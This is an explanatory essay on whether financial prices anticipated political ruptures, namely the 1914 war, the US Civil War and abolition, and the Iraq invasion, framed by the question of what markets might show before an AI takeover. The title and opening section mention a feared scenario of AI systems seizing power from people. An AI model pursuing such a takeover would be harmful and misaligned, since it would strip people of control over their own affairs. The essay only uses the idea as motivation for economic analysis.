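# Did financial markets foresee wars, revolutions and expropriations, and what would they show before an AI takeover?

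## How a price can contain a political forecast

A bond or a share is a claim on future payments, so its price depends on whether investors expect the claim to be honoured. Wars, revolutions, coups and seizures of property have ended many such claims. Economists and historians have studied old price records to find out whether investors saw these events coming, by checking whether prices fell beforehand, how early and by how much. Their findings are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers fear that AI systems, or a few people in control of them, could one day take power from everybody else. If investors shared that fear, asset prices should show some trace of it.

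No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check prices against one. The closest test is the record of past political discontinuities, meaning abrupt changes in who rules or in which claims the rulers honour. The historian Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, studied bonds, shares, currencies and commodities in London and New York around the two world wars and the early Cold War. He did so partly because economists had studied financial crises far more than great wars, although wars account for about a third of the economic disasters on record in the richer countries. He found that investors in the late 1930s tried to apply the lessons of 1914, but the lessons fitted badly because weapons and financial regulation had changed. Lessons from past wars may fit an AI takeover even worse.

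### Bonds, shares and a lasting risk

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The borrower, often a government, pays a fixed sum each year and usually repays the loan on a set date. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns on the bond at its current price. A bond that pays 5 a year yields 5% if it costs 100 and 6.25% if it costs 80, so the yield rises when the price falls. A share is part-ownership of a company, and its owner has a right to part of the profits rather than a fixed sum. Shares are harder to read than bonds because their prices move with every change in the outlook for business as well as with political danger.

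The spread is the gap between the yield of a risky bond and that of a safe one. In London before the First World War, the safe one was the consol, a British government bond that paid interest but had no repayment date. By Ferguson's count, only two governments with bonds on the London market in 1913, Greece and Nicaragua, had spreads of more than two percentage points over consols.

How large should a spread be? Three quantities decide it. Call the safe yield r. Call the hazard h: the chance per year that the feared event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the recovery R: the share of the bond's value that the owner keeps if it does happen. An investor who holds the risky bond for a year collects its yield, y, and on average loses h times (1 − R). If average returns are all that matters to investors, they will hold the risky bond only when what remains equals the safe yield.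 Hence:

y = r + h(1 − R)

A perpetual bond that pays 3.5 a year is worth 100 when investors see no danger and safe bonds yield 3.5%, close to what consols yielded in 1914. If investors come to believe there is a 1% chance each year of a revolution that would leave them with a quarter of the bond's value, the yield must rise to 3.5% + 1% × 0.75, or 4.25%. The price then falls to 3.5 / 0.0425, or about 82.

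A danger of 1% a year can take 18% off the price of a perpetual bond because the holder faces it every year, and over thirty years it adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance. The same danger would take less than 1% off a bond repaid in twelve months.

The bond falls from 100 to 82 when investors change their minds about the risk, which need not happen near the date of the revolution. If they have believed in the 1% all along, the bond stays at 82 until the day the revolution succeeds, then falls to about 21. A market can therefore price a risk correctly for decades and still give no lead time. Lead time here means how long before the event prices began a lasting fall that an observer can tie to it.

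The bond would also fall to 82 if the safe yield, r, rose from 3.5% to 4.25%, without anyone expecting a revolution. Comparing the bond with a safe one removes this problem as long as a safe one exists and nothing else, such as expected economic growth, is moving r. If a danger threatens every bond, there is no safe one to compare with.

### One looming event

Many political dangers are single events that soon either happen or pass, rather than a steady hazard. For example, an army that masses on a border may invade or go home within weeks. The arithmetic is simpler for such events, because the fall in price equals the probability of the event times the loss it would cause. If war would cut the value of a bond from 100 to 25, and investors put the chance of war at 10%, the bond should trade at 92.5.

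A price of 82 could mean that investors see about a 24% chance of war this summer, or that they see a 1% chance of disaster every year forever.

Contracts of different lengths help to tell these apart. Pan and Singleton (2008), in *Default and Recovery Implicit in the Term Structure of Sovereign CDS Spreads*, studied credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts that pay out when a borrower fails to honour its bonds. They used daily prices from 2001 to 2006 for cover lasting one to ten years. Five-year cover on Turkish government debt normally cost more per year than one-year cover, by 1.85 percentage points on average. This could reverse in a crisis, as it did on 29 March 2001, amid the devaluation of the Turkish lira, when one-year cover cost 2.5 points more than five-year cover. That is the pattern to expect when investors think the danger is close and will pass if the country survives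 it.

The weeks before the American invasion of Iraq offer a clear example of "probability times loss", because there was a second price that tracked the probability alone, which historians almost never have. Tradesports, an online betting exchange based in Ireland, ran a market in a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date, and nothing otherwise. A price of $7.50 therefore implied a 75% chance that he would be gone. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) compared movements in this contract with movements in shares. When the chance of his removal rose by 10 percentage points, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 1.5%. Scaling that from 10 points to 100 implies that war would reduce share prices by about 15%.

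The same method worked for oil. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of war added about $1 to the price of a barrel, which implied that oil would cost about $10 more with war than with peace. When oil was at $35 and the probability of war was 75%, the implied prices were $27.50 with peace and $37.50 with war, so the market price matched neither outcome.

The 15% estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from small movements over five months to one very large one. The contract would also have paid out on a palace coup with no invasion, although Leigh and colleagues ran several checks and judged it a plausible measure of the chance of war. The 15% was also almost ten times too big to be explained by the temporary loss of 1% or 2% of national output that economists' models predicted. Investors may have been pricing broader consequences that the models left out, and may also have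 been demanding a higher return for bearing the risk.

### One price, two unknowns

Without the betting contract, the method fails, because a single price cannot determine both the probability and the loss. All four combinations below give the perpetual bond from the earlier example the same price.

| Hazard per year | Recovery | Yield | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | nothing | 4.25% | 82 |
| 1% | a quarter | 4.25% | 82 |
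| 3% | three quarters | 4.25% | 82 |
| 7.5% | nine tenths | 4.25% | 82 |

The first row describes an unlikely event with a large loss, and the last a likely event with a small one. Bond prices alone cannot separate these cases because the hazard and the loss rate affect the price only as a product, as Pan and Singleton show formally for bonds whose holders recover a fraction of market value. Default swaps can separate them in principle. Their payout is a fraction of the bond's face value, so the loss rate scales the cost of one-year and ten-year cover by the same factor. Dividing one cost by the other cancels the loss rate and leaves a ratio that depends on the hazard.

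In practice, it is hard to separate the chance of default from the loss in a default using prices alone. Several traders told Pan and Singleton that they simply assumed a loss of 75% for every country. When Pan and Singleton estimated the loss from the data, they got about 23% for Mexico and 24% for Turkey, against 83% for South Korea. Five-year cover on Mexico cost 1.66% a year on average. Under the simple formula, that same price implies a hazard of about 2.2% a year if the loss is 75%, but more than 7% if it is 23%. Over a period as short as the five years of data, simulated spreads for Mexico and Turkey looked much the same under either assumption, and Pan and Singleton used the traders' 75% for the rest of their analysis.

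Past defaults narrow the range a little. The rating agency Moody's put recoveries in a handful of defaults around the turn of the century between 28% of face value (Argentina) and 69% (Ukraine). But in those cases a government still existed and wanted to borrow again, whereas after a revolution bondholders may have nobody to negotiate with.

In a civil war, bond prices can sometimes be converted almost directly into odds of victory, because the loss to bondholders is close to all or nothing. If the winner pays its own debts and the loser's become worthless, the chance that a side repays its bonds equals its chance of winning. *Victory or repudiation?* (Mitchener, Oosterlinck, Weidenmier and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to Nationalist debt in the Chinese civil war and found that prices pointed to a Communist victory three years before it came. If a third party might pay the loser's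 debts, however, the bonds keep some value even when their issuer is sure to lose, and the implied odds of its victory are too high.

Both formulas also wrongly assume that investors are indifferent to risk. Investors want extra return on assets that may collapse in bad times, just as most householders pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average. The hazard calculated from either formula will therefore usually be higher than investors believe it is, and the gap grows if the event would leave the investors themselves poor.

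Pan and Singleton found this extra charge in their data. Mexican spreads moved over time as though the risk of default rose in a crisis and then subsided. But the cost of long-term cover made sense only if buyers paid as though the risk, once up, would keep growing. The charge moved together across Mexico, Turkey and South Korea, which have little in common politically, and it rose and fell with investors' nervousness in the American stock market. A country's bonds can therefore fall in price because investors elsewhere have become less willing to take risks.

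### The peso problem

From 1954 the Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar. In the early 1970s, pesos for later delivery traded below that rate, and Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones. The official rate held until August 1976, when the government let the peso float and it lost more than a third of its value in dollars. Until then, anyone who compared those prices with what happened next would have concluded that traders kept making the same mistake.

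The traders had allowed all along for a devaluation that was unlikely in any given month. Economists have since used the name "peso problem" for prices that look wrong in hindsight because they reflected the chance of an event that did not occur in the period studied. *Understanding Asset Values* (2000), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains that the possibility of an extreme outcome can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not". Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that a small chance of a very large change can invalidate the standard tests of whether a currency market uses information well. His example was trade between the mark and the pound during the German hyperinflation.

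Hope, like fear, can produce a peso problem. In February 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the Tsar's debts, but a leading Tsarist bond kept much of its value in Paris for the next two years. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck, 2004) attributes the price to rescues that investors could reasonably expect but that never came.

Political upheavals also raise the opposite problem, and historians are more exposed to it because they study the revolutions that happened. Suppose investors in twenty countries each saw a 5% chance of a revolution that would cost bondholders 75% of their money. Bonds in all twenty countries would trade less than 4% below their value without that risk. One revolution then takes place, as the odds would suggest. A historian who looks only at that country will find that bond prices had hardly moved and conclude that investors failed to see the danger, although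 they had the odds exactly right. A single case can't show whether investors judged a risk correctly or failed to imagine it.

### When a market can be said to have foreseen something

To judge whether investors foresaw an event, we need to know when prices began to fall. If prices fall only after newspapers have reported an ultimatum, investors are reacting to the news. A fall that starts earlier and lasts is better evidence of foresight, since a dip that reverses within a week is hard to tell from ordinary noise. Daily prices make this timing look more precise than it is. Russian news could take days or weeks to reach Paris in 1918, so Oosterlinck measured price changes over three days and over a week as well as from one trading day to the next.

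The size of a price fall means little until it is converted into a probability. If war would destroy three quarters of a bond's value, a 3% drop amounts to a 4% chance of war. Newspapers might report that drop as alarm on the exchange, even though investors would still be 96% confident of peace.

Tying the fall to the event is usually the hardest part. The standard tool is the event study, which compares price changes around a dated event with the changes expected without it. It works well for surprises but badly for wars that are widely expected. Leigh and colleagues point out that by the time such a war begins, prices already reflect a probability close to 100%, so they move little on the day. On their figures, once the chance of war stood at 75%, the outbreak itself should have moved American shares by less than 4%, though the war as a whole lowered them by 15%. An estimate based only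 on the first day of fighting would therefore capture about a quarter of the damage.

The same news can also move prices in opposite directions at different times. Amihud and Wohl (2004) found in *Political News and Stock Prices* that higher odds of Saddam's fall lowered share prices before the invasion of Iraq, when they signalled a costly war, and raised them during the war, when they signalled a quick end to it. Share prices fell gradually before the war, so even well-publicised odds took time to affect them fully.

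Investors may foresee an event such as a war and still badly misjudge how much they will lose. Options, which are contracts that pay out only if a price passes a set level, can show how likely investors think losses of different sizes are. Before the Iraq war, they implied a 70% chance that war would lower American share prices by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger fall. Most historical markets had no such options, so the only evidence of whether investors there misjudged the loss is how far prices kept falling after the event had become certain.

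Prices reveal what investors expected only if people were free to trade. In 1914 the major stock exchanges closed, some for as long as five months, just when their prices would have been most informative. Even when an exchange is open, a price may reflect only a few small deals. In December 1917 the French financial press described the Paris market in Russian bonds as non-existent because sellers could find no buyers. Governments can also hold prices up by law. Ferguson attributes the fall in British long-term interest rates during the Second World War to government controls on the capital market. If he is right, the fall is not evidence that investors thought lending to Britain had become safer.

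## Slave prices in New Orleans before the American Civil War, 1856 to 1861

In New Orleans, owners and traders kept buying and selling enslaved people through Abraham Lincoln's election, the secession of the Southern states and the first months of the American Civil War. By the end of 1865 the United States had abolished slavery, almost everywhere without compensating the owners. The sale prices show what owners expected shortly before the law stopped recognising their ownership of enslaved people.

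Traders kept enslaved men, women and children in squalid pens in the business district, and about half of the sales split families, according to the American Economic Association's *Did Lincoln's resolve take the South by surprise?* (2016). After the war, many survivors spent decades looking for lost relatives through newspaper notices. In the cotton-growing states, enslaved people accounted for 44% of all recorded wealth in 1859. Owners lost this wealth at abolition because the people they had enslaved became free, and no price in the records measures what that freedom was worth.

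### The sales and the index

Louisiana law treated enslaved people like real estate, so a buyer needed a written record of the sale to establish title. Calomiris and Pritchett (2013), in *Betting on Secession*, used the handwritten registers of the New Orleans Conveyance Office, which give the date, price and terms of each sale and the age and sex of the person sold. They found sales of more than 16,000 people from October 1856 to August 1861. They dropped records that lacked an age, sex, date or price, and those that gave one price for a whole group, which left 10,177 records.

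A plain monthly average would mislead, because traders brought mostly young men to the city for the winter sales, and young men cost the most. Calomiris and Pritchett therefore estimated how much each recorded feature added to a price, such as age, sex, skills, a warranty, sale on credit, or sale together with small children. These features accounted for about 58% of the variation in prices. Calomiris and Pritchett then averaged the unexplained part of each price by month. When that average rises, buyers are paying more for a similar person on similar terms.

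Such an index can move for reasons unrelated to politics. To estimate how slave prices would have moved without political influences, Calomiris and Pritchett built a second version that adjusts for the price of cotton and the price of British consols, a measure of long-term interest rates. Unexpectedly, higher cotton prices went with lower slave prices. They attribute this to productivity, which they think drove most changes in the cotton price after 1850. Better methods increased the harvest and lowered the price of cotton, but made each enslaved worker more profitable to own.

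The second version reduces the boom before the war from 39% to about 17%, but the fall that followed only from 32% to 27%. Cotton and interest rates therefore explain a good part of the boom and little of the fall. Calomiris and Pritchett gave more weight to the simpler index because the second one implied a seasonal pattern that contradicts earlier research on the New Orleans market.

### What prices did

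| Period | Main events | Change in the simpler index |
|---|---|---|
| November 1857 to May 1860 | Recovery from a banking panic | +39% |
| May to November 1860 | Lincoln's nomination, campaign and election | −14% |
| November 1860 to April 1861 | Seven states secede and form the Confederacy | −1% |
| April to August 1861 | War begins | −20% |
| May 1860 to August 1861 | All of the last three periods | −32% |

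Calomiris and Pritchett put the two large falls at 17% and 24%, measured against the lower price at the end of each period. As a share of the starting price, which the table uses, the falls are 14% and 20%.

In the version of the index published in 2016, the price of a healthy, unskilled man of twenty rose from a low of about $816 after the panic of 1857 to a peak of $1,225 in the summer of 1860. By August 1861 the index had fallen about 35% from its peak, which would put the price near $800, slightly below the low after the panic.

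Slave prices in New Orleans peaked less than a year before the first shots of the war. No event in the preceding years of conflict over slavery had moved them much. In March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. New Orleans newspapers celebrated, but within two weeks some were warning that the ruling might help a Northern anti-slavery party win the presidency. Prices rose by less than 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. They rose by about 1% after John Brown's armed raid on Harpers Ferry in October 1859, which was meant to start a slave revolt.

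Lincoln's election was different, with prices about 12% lower in the six weeks after it than in the six weeks before. Some dealers had expected a fall. In September 1860 the Richmond auctioneers Betts and Gregory told clients to sell at once, since prices were high and "the Chances are they will be lower". Traders who bought people in the upper South with borrowed money and resold them in New Orleans some months later had reason to watch politics closely, because an unexpected fall in prices in between could bankrupt them.

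Slave prices barely changed during the secession winter. Calomiris and Pritchett suggest that owners could not tell whether leaving the Union would protect slavery or endanger it. The close vote in Georgia's convention, which chose secession by 166 to 130, supports this. *Domino Secessions* (Lacroix, Mitchener and Oosterlinck, 2026) found that investors in state bonds did revise their views, first at Lincoln's election and again as one state after another left. A state's bonds depended on what that state did, but the price of an enslaved person in New Orleans depended on whether secession as a whole would succeed.

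Prices began to fall again after the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter in April 1861, when Lincoln called up troops and blockaded Southern ports. The largest drop around any single event, about 15%, came with the First Battle of Manassas in July, which the Confederacy won. Calomiris and Pritchett infer that the battle mattered because it proved that Lincoln would invade. They conclude that slaveholders had counted on the North letting the South secede.

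Slave prices were therefore a poor forecast of the war. Their lasting fall began during a public election campaign and deepened when troops were already mobilising. The number of sales also dropped sharply from late 1860, so the 1861 figures come from a smaller market.

### Did owners fear abolition?

A one-third fall in slave prices could mean that owners expected slavery to survive but the war to ruin the cotton trade or bring heavy taxes. It could also mean that they had begun to fear abolition without compensation. Calomiris and Pritchett tried to separate these explanations by comparing the prices of enslaved people of different ages.

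A small child brought an owner no profit, because food and clothing cost more than the child's work earned. Buyers paid for children only because they expected profits years later, whereas a grown man's earnings started at once. If buyers came to fear that slavery would end within the next few decades, children's prices should have fallen by a larger percentage than men's, because buyers stood to lose nearly all of a child's working life but only the later part of a man's. Young women's prices should also have fallen by a larger percentage than men's, though by less than children's, because they included the value that owners placed on children the women might bear.

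Calomiris and Pritchett estimated how slave prices varied with age before and after Lincoln's election. The later price curve was lower but had the same shape. They also found that prices for children up to twelve and for women from 16 to 28 fell about as fast as prices for other slaves. They attributed the fall mainly to owners' fear of war and its costs rather than to fear of abolition without payment.

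A simple calculation shows how big a gap the test was looking for. Suppose a working adult will bring the owner the same net sum every year for thirty years, and a child will do the same for thirty years, starting ten years from now. Buyers discount future money at 8% a year, the rate Calomiris and Pritchett used for sales on credit, and owners receive no compensation if slavery is abolished.

| What buyers come to expect | Fall in adult's price | Fall in child's price |
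|---|---|---|
| A 4% chance of abolition every year from now on | 31% | 54% |
| Certain abolition in twelve years | 33% | 84% |
| No earnings at all for five years, then normal | 35% | 0% |
| Earnings lower by a third for good | 33% | 33% |
| A 35% chance that a war ends slavery within a year | 32% | 35% |

Each of the five beliefs would lower the price of an adult by about a third. The test works well for a slow threat, such as a series of Republican governments that gradually ended slavery. Children's prices should then have collapsed, and they did not. The belief in the last row is also a fear of abolition without compensation, but it would leave a gap of only about three percentage points between adults and children. That gap is too small to detect in these records, because owners seldom sold children separately, which makes the children's index erratic.

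Hallwood (2017), in *Comment*, objects that Calomiris and Pritchett treated people of different ages like bonds of different lengths, with a risk of default lasting decades, perhaps until 1888, when slavery ended in the Western Hemisphere. Hardly anyone in 1861 expected a war of that length, and many people on both sides thought it would be short. Lincoln first called up troops for three months. If owners expected the fighting to settle the future of slavery soon, a fear of losing everything would have lowered prices for people of all ages by about the same percentage.

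Hallwood adds that owners might have expected some compensation, and Congress did pay owners when it freed the enslaved people of the District of Columbia in April 1862. The prospect of compensation supports his case less than the short war does. If owners expected to recover the same fraction of value for enslaved people of every age, compensation would shrink the loss on adults and children alike, but it would not remove the gap between them that a long-running risk creates.

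Hallwood also suggests that buyers may have used a higher discount rate for prime field hands, who cost up to five times as much as children, because more money was at stake. On the arithmetic above, that makes the puzzle worse, because a buyer who discounts heavily gives less weight to distant years. A lasting risk of abolition would then take less off the adult's price, and the gap between adult and child would widen. The argument works only if buyers became more cautious about expensive purchases during the crisis, and Hallwood gives no evidence that they did.

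The short-war objection holds and defeats the inference that owners did not fear abolition, but it does not establish that they did. The row in which earnings are permanently lower by a third fits the records equally well, and it is close to what Calomiris and Pritchett believe. The loss would have to be lasting, because a few bad years would have lowered the prices of working adults but not of children, whose earnings would have come after the war. Taxes on slave wealth or a permanent loss of cotton customers could have caused such a loss.

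Hallwood doubts both. Direct taxes covered only 8% of Confederate war spending, and in July 1861 the Confederate vice president told an audience that England and France would have to keep buying Southern cotton. But buyers in 1861 could not know how little their government would tax them, and a wartime speech is weak evidence of what they privately believed. Railway shares give some support to the other side. An index of Southern railways quoted in New Orleans fell by 23% from May 1860 to April 1861, by which time slave prices had fallen by about 15%. Shareholders would have kept their railways after abolition, so investors must have expected broader economic damage.

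The price records give only a rough upper limit on the probability buyers gave to abolition, because one price cannot determine both the probability and the size of the loss. If fear of quick abolition without compensation explains the whole fall in prices, buyers in August 1861 put its chance at about 35%, or lower if they also wanted extra return for bearing the risk.

### Price and yearly hire

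Owners also hired people out by the year, and the hire price could help decide between the two readings. It depended on what a person's work would earn that year, while the purchase price also depended on all the later years. Dividing the purchase price by the yearly hire gives a measure of how long buyers expected slavery to last. Suppose the hire is $100 a year after upkeep and buyers discount at 8%. Buyers who expected thirty years of ownership would pay $1,126, those who expected twelve years would pay $754, and those who expected five would pay $399.

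If buyers expect slaves' earnings to be permanently lower, the price of a slave and the annual hire fall together, and the ratio of price to hire does not change. If they fear abolition, the price falls but the hire for the coming year does not. A collapse in the ratio during 1861 would therefore support Hallwood, while a steady ratio would support Calomiris and Pritchett. A short wartime slump would raise the ratio, because the hire would fall further than the price.

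The New Orleans registers record only sales, and the best-known figures for hires are five-year averages that stop in 1860. These sources therefore can't show how the ratio of sale prices to hire rates changed during the crisis.

For the longer run, earnings from cotton can be used in place of the hire. The historian Ulrich Phillips took a similar approach in 1918, using the ratio of slave prices to cotton prices much as investors now use the ratio of a share's price to the company's earnings. The ratio rose more than sixfold between 1805 and 1860, and Phillips concluded that speculators had driven slave prices too high. Later economists objected that he had left out productivity.

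*Investor Sentiment and the Price of Slaves in the U.S. South* (Mourier 2014) uses estimates that cotton output per worker rose from about one bale in 1800 to more than four in 1860. Adjusting for that removes most of the sixfold rise and leaves slave prices about one and a half times as high, relative to cotton earnings, as in 1800. Mourier assumes that only about half of the work went into cotton and that output of other crops did not grow, which leaves a rise of about two and a half times. Either way, buyers on the eve of the war were paying more for each dollar of yearly earnings than buyers in 1800. Lower interest rates may explain part of that, but buyers who thought slavery was nearing its end would have paid less.

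In a master's essay, Mourier models what prices should have been each year from survival rates, births, cotton prices and output. He treats the gap between the modelled and actual prices as a measure of owners' confidence. By this measure, the rise before the war was more moderate than the raw prices suggest, and Britain's and France's abolition of slavery in their colonies stands out as an influence on confidence. The measure is annual, so it cannot date any loss of confidence within 1860 or 1861.

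In Brazil, by contrast, slave prices did reflect the coming abolition. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, after a law of 1871 had declared the newborn children of enslaved mothers free. Calomiris and Pritchett cite work by Pedro de Mello, who found that the prices of enslaved people in their twenties fell relative to those of older people before abolition. Buyers expected to lose the later working years of the young, while older people had few such years left. Comparing prices across ages can detect a slow political process like Brazil's, whose direction was visible for more than a decade, but not a war that might settle everything within months.

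### Confederate bonds and the odds of victory

The New Orleans index ends in August 1861, four months into the war. Evidence for the rest of the war comes from investors who lent to the Confederate government. Hallwood points to doubts among them from the start. The government had trouble selling its bonds in the first days of the war, and the price of gold in Confederate dollars was already rising.

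The Confederacy was an unattractive borrower even apart from the war. Several of its states had defaulted on foreign loans in the 1840s, and its president, Jefferson Davis, had argued in Congress for repudiating state debts. It still sold cotton bonds in England, though these paid for less than 2% of its spending (Weidenmier 2004, *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*). Holders could exchange the bonds for cotton, so their price also depended on the cotton market and the chance of getting cotton past the Northern blockade. Confederate gold bonds, which traded in Amsterdam, are a clearer guide to the odds of a Southern victory because holders could expect little if the South lost.

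Both kinds of bond fell steeply after the Confederate defeats at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863. In a 2007 paper on the gold bonds, Oosterlinck and Weidenmier estimated that the implied chance of Southern victory was about 42% before news of those battles and about 15% by the end of the year. The later study, *Victory or repudiation?*, likewise finds that investors never gave the Confederacy much more than a 40% chance of survival.

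These odds depend on the assumption that a victorious South would have paid its debts. Investors may have doubted this after the defaults of the 1840s, and if so, they thought victory more likely than the bond price implies. They thought it less likely if they hoped the North would honour part of the debt. These were also European investors with no stake in the plantations, so we cannot infer what a slaveholder in Louisiana believed from their 42% odds in the summer of 1863.

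By December 1863 investors in Amsterdam had largely given up on the Confederacy, sixteen months before its main army surrendered. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred the federal government and the states from paying any Confederate debt or any claim for the loss or emancipation of a slave.

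## The London bond market and the outbreak of war in July 1914

Slave buyers in New Orleans had an election campaign and a winter of secession to warn them of war, but investors in London in 1914 had only five weeks. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia mobilised on 31 July. Germany declared war on Russia the next day and on France on 3 August, and Britain joined on 4 August.

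London was then the world's biggest capital market, and its investors traded the bonds of all these powers. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson 2006) compared bond prices with commentary in the financial press from the 1840s to 1914. Ferguson's 2008 study of the world wars added weekly figures for June and July 1914. He concluded in both that the war took investors by surprise.

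Investors knew what a war would cost them. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005), an early draft of the 2006 study, quotes a forecast that *The Economist* printed in 1885. It predicted heavy government borrowing, a drain of gold from London and panic in Berlin and Paris, and for Russia "little else than bankruptcy, possibly accompanied by revolution". In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately lower the price of securities everywhere by 25% to 50%. How likely investors thought a war was remains an open question.

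### The calm after 1880

Until about 1880 the bonds of Austria, France, Germany and Russia swung sharply on political news. Austria paid 6% or 7% in good times and more than 10% in crises, according to Safehaven's *Deceived By a Mirage*, a blog post that summarises Ferguson's 2006 article. After 1880 political events moved London prices much less. Even the crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the decade before the war caused, in Ferguson's words, "scarcely a tremor".

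Ferguson considered several explanations. Governments that joined the gold standard, which tied their currencies to a fixed weight of gold, could no longer easily repay lenders in debased money. Capital also moved more freely between countries, and the great powers had changed how they taxed and borrowed. He thought the growing separation of national bond markets explained more than any of these. Ferguson (2005), in *The Paradox of Diminishing Risk (Perception) in a Dangerous World*, points out that new savings banks across the richer countries were collecting small savers' money and favoured their own government's bonds, often because the law required it. The more of a country's bonds its own savers held, the fewer remained with foreigners who might sell on bad political news.

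Research on poorer countries supports his doubts about gold. Schularick's *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Price Bubbles* (2006) found that the average spread on the bonds of 28 of these countries fell from about 4.5 percentage points in the early 1880s to less than 1.5 in 1913. Even the studies most favourable to the gold standard estimate that it lowered spreads by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Spreads fell a lot for China and Spain, which stayed off gold for most or all of the period, but only a little for Russia, which was on it for most of the period. Lighter debt burdens explained more of the fall, but a large part remained unexplained. By 1910 investors were lending to Serbia on much the same terms as to Japan and Brazil, at 1.5 to 1.7 points above consols.

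Separate national markets could explain why the London price of a French bond stopped reacting to French politics. They can't explain the calm in the consol market, because a European war would hurt the British government's credit wherever its lenders lived. Ferguson concedes that the separation does not explain why investors in London saw the danger so late in 1914.

Investors of the period still reacted to war in general. Mauro, Sussman and Yafeh found in *Bloodshed or Reforms* that news of wars and political violence moved the spreads of poorer borrowers between 1870 and 1913, while news of institutional reforms seldom moved them quickly.

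### War scares in Brussels and Istanbul

Verdickt, in *Is bad news ever good for stocks?*, measured how share prices on the Brussels exchange responded to talk of war from 1885 to 1913. The exchange was one of the largest in the world and listed companies that operated in many countries. He searched *The Economist* for articles on war or the military that also used a word such as "threat", "tension", "outbreak" or "invasion". He read the results and discarded about 9% that dealt with something else, such as the aftermath of a war, which left 2,158 articles.

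Shares fell by about 3% in the month that talk of a threat increased, and by about 9% when news of actual fighting increased. They recovered after a threat but kept drifting down after an outbreak. The published version, *The Effect of War Risk on Managerial and Investor Behavior* (Verdickt 2020), also reports that managers cut dividends in response to war news and put off selling new shares to the public.

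Investors in Brussels were therefore paying attention, but they only reacted to news as it arrived. Although the data end in December 1913, before the July crisis, they show that for almost thirty years investors who bought shares during a war scare could usually expect prices to recover. This may have been a peso problem, meaning that buying looked safe only because the great war had not yet come. Either way, their experience of war scares gave investors little reason to sell in July 1914.

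The Ottoman Empire fought Italy in 1911 and 1912 and then fought two wars in the Balkans. The Economic History Society's *Ottoman stock returns during the Turco-Italian and Balkan Wars of 1910-1914* reports that only three of ten shares in Istanbul reacted to the Italian war, and those only slightly. Ottoman government bonds reacted more strongly, as one would expect, since the state has to pay for a war.

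In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) make the boldest claim for an early signal. They examined falling bond prices before 1914 and suggest that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans led investors to begin anticipating major wars, though they also stress how hard such wars were to foresee. But a country's bonds lose value when there is fighting on its borders, whether or not investors expect Germany and Britain to join in.

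### Five weeks in the summer of 1914

The weekly figures in Ferguson's 2008 study come from *The Economist*. The last column shows the interest rate on the safest short-term loans to merchants. This rate rises when cash is scarce.

| 1914 | British consols | French | Russian | Austrian | German | Merchants' bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 3.39% | 3.49% | 4.13% | 4.82% | 3.90% | 2.50% |
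| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.59% | 4.13% | 4.71% | 3.90% | 2.38% |
| 3 July | 3.31% | 3.58% | 4.13% | 4.65% | 3.90% | 1.88% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.65% | 3.92% | 2.00% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 4.94% | 3.92% | 2.13% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.69% | 4.13% | 5.00% | 3.95% | 2.56% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 3.64% | 4.24% | 5.13% | 4.11% | 5.00% |

The yield on Austrian bonds fell in the week after the assassination. It jumped in the week to 17 July, before Austria had sent its ultimatum, and the bonds' price fell by nearly 6%. This fits Ferguson's (2020) account, in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, that the Vienna stock exchange began to slide on 13 July.

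In Hamburg, the banker Max Warburg began reducing his holdings immediately after the assassination, and by 20 July the city's main banks were trying to contain a panic on the exchange. The Hamburg market probably reacted early because German officials had been dropping hints. On 18 July the Kaiser asked that the shipping magnate Albert Ballin be told of a possible mobilisation. Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014), a short review of Richard Roberts's history of the London crisis, contrasts the banker Lord Rothschild, who expected the trouble to pass, with people elsewhere who "had known better".

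Consols, meanwhile, did not move. The first English-language report Ferguson could find linking the Balkan crisis to financial trouble appeared on page 19 of *The Times* on 22 July. That day Rothschild wrote to his relatives in Paris that Serbia would probably give way. British newspapers were more worried about possible civil conflict in Ulster. As late as 30 July the *Manchester Guardian* wrote, "We care as little for Belgrade as Belgrade does for Manchester."

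The weekly figures are less precise than they look. The Russian yield stood at exactly 4.13% for eight weeks, probably because hardly anybody was trading the bond. Ferguson's two studies also give different figures for the last week of July. In the 2006 article, French yields rose by 0.22 percentage points between 22 and 30 July, and Austrian and Russian yields by nearly half a point, far more than in the table. In both sets of figures, consols moved mainly after 22 July.

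### The odds in the Austrian price

The price of an Austrian bond that paid 4 a year fell by about 9% in July 1914, from about 86 on the 10th (a yield of 4.65%) to about 78 on the 31st (5.13%). If investors expected a great war to halve the bond's value, as in Bloch's worst case, the fall implies that they put the chance of war at roughly one in five. If they expected to lose only 23%, the fall in Austrian bonds by the end of 1914, the implied chance was about two in five. Ferguson worked out the 23% from scattered prices printed after July, so it may exclude July's fall. In that case the total loss was about 30% and the implied chance was nearer one in three.

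All of these odds probably overstate how likely investors thought a war between the great powers was. By 31 July Austria was already fighting Serbia, and that war alone would have cost Austria's bondholders something. Many investors were also selling whatever they could to raise cash.

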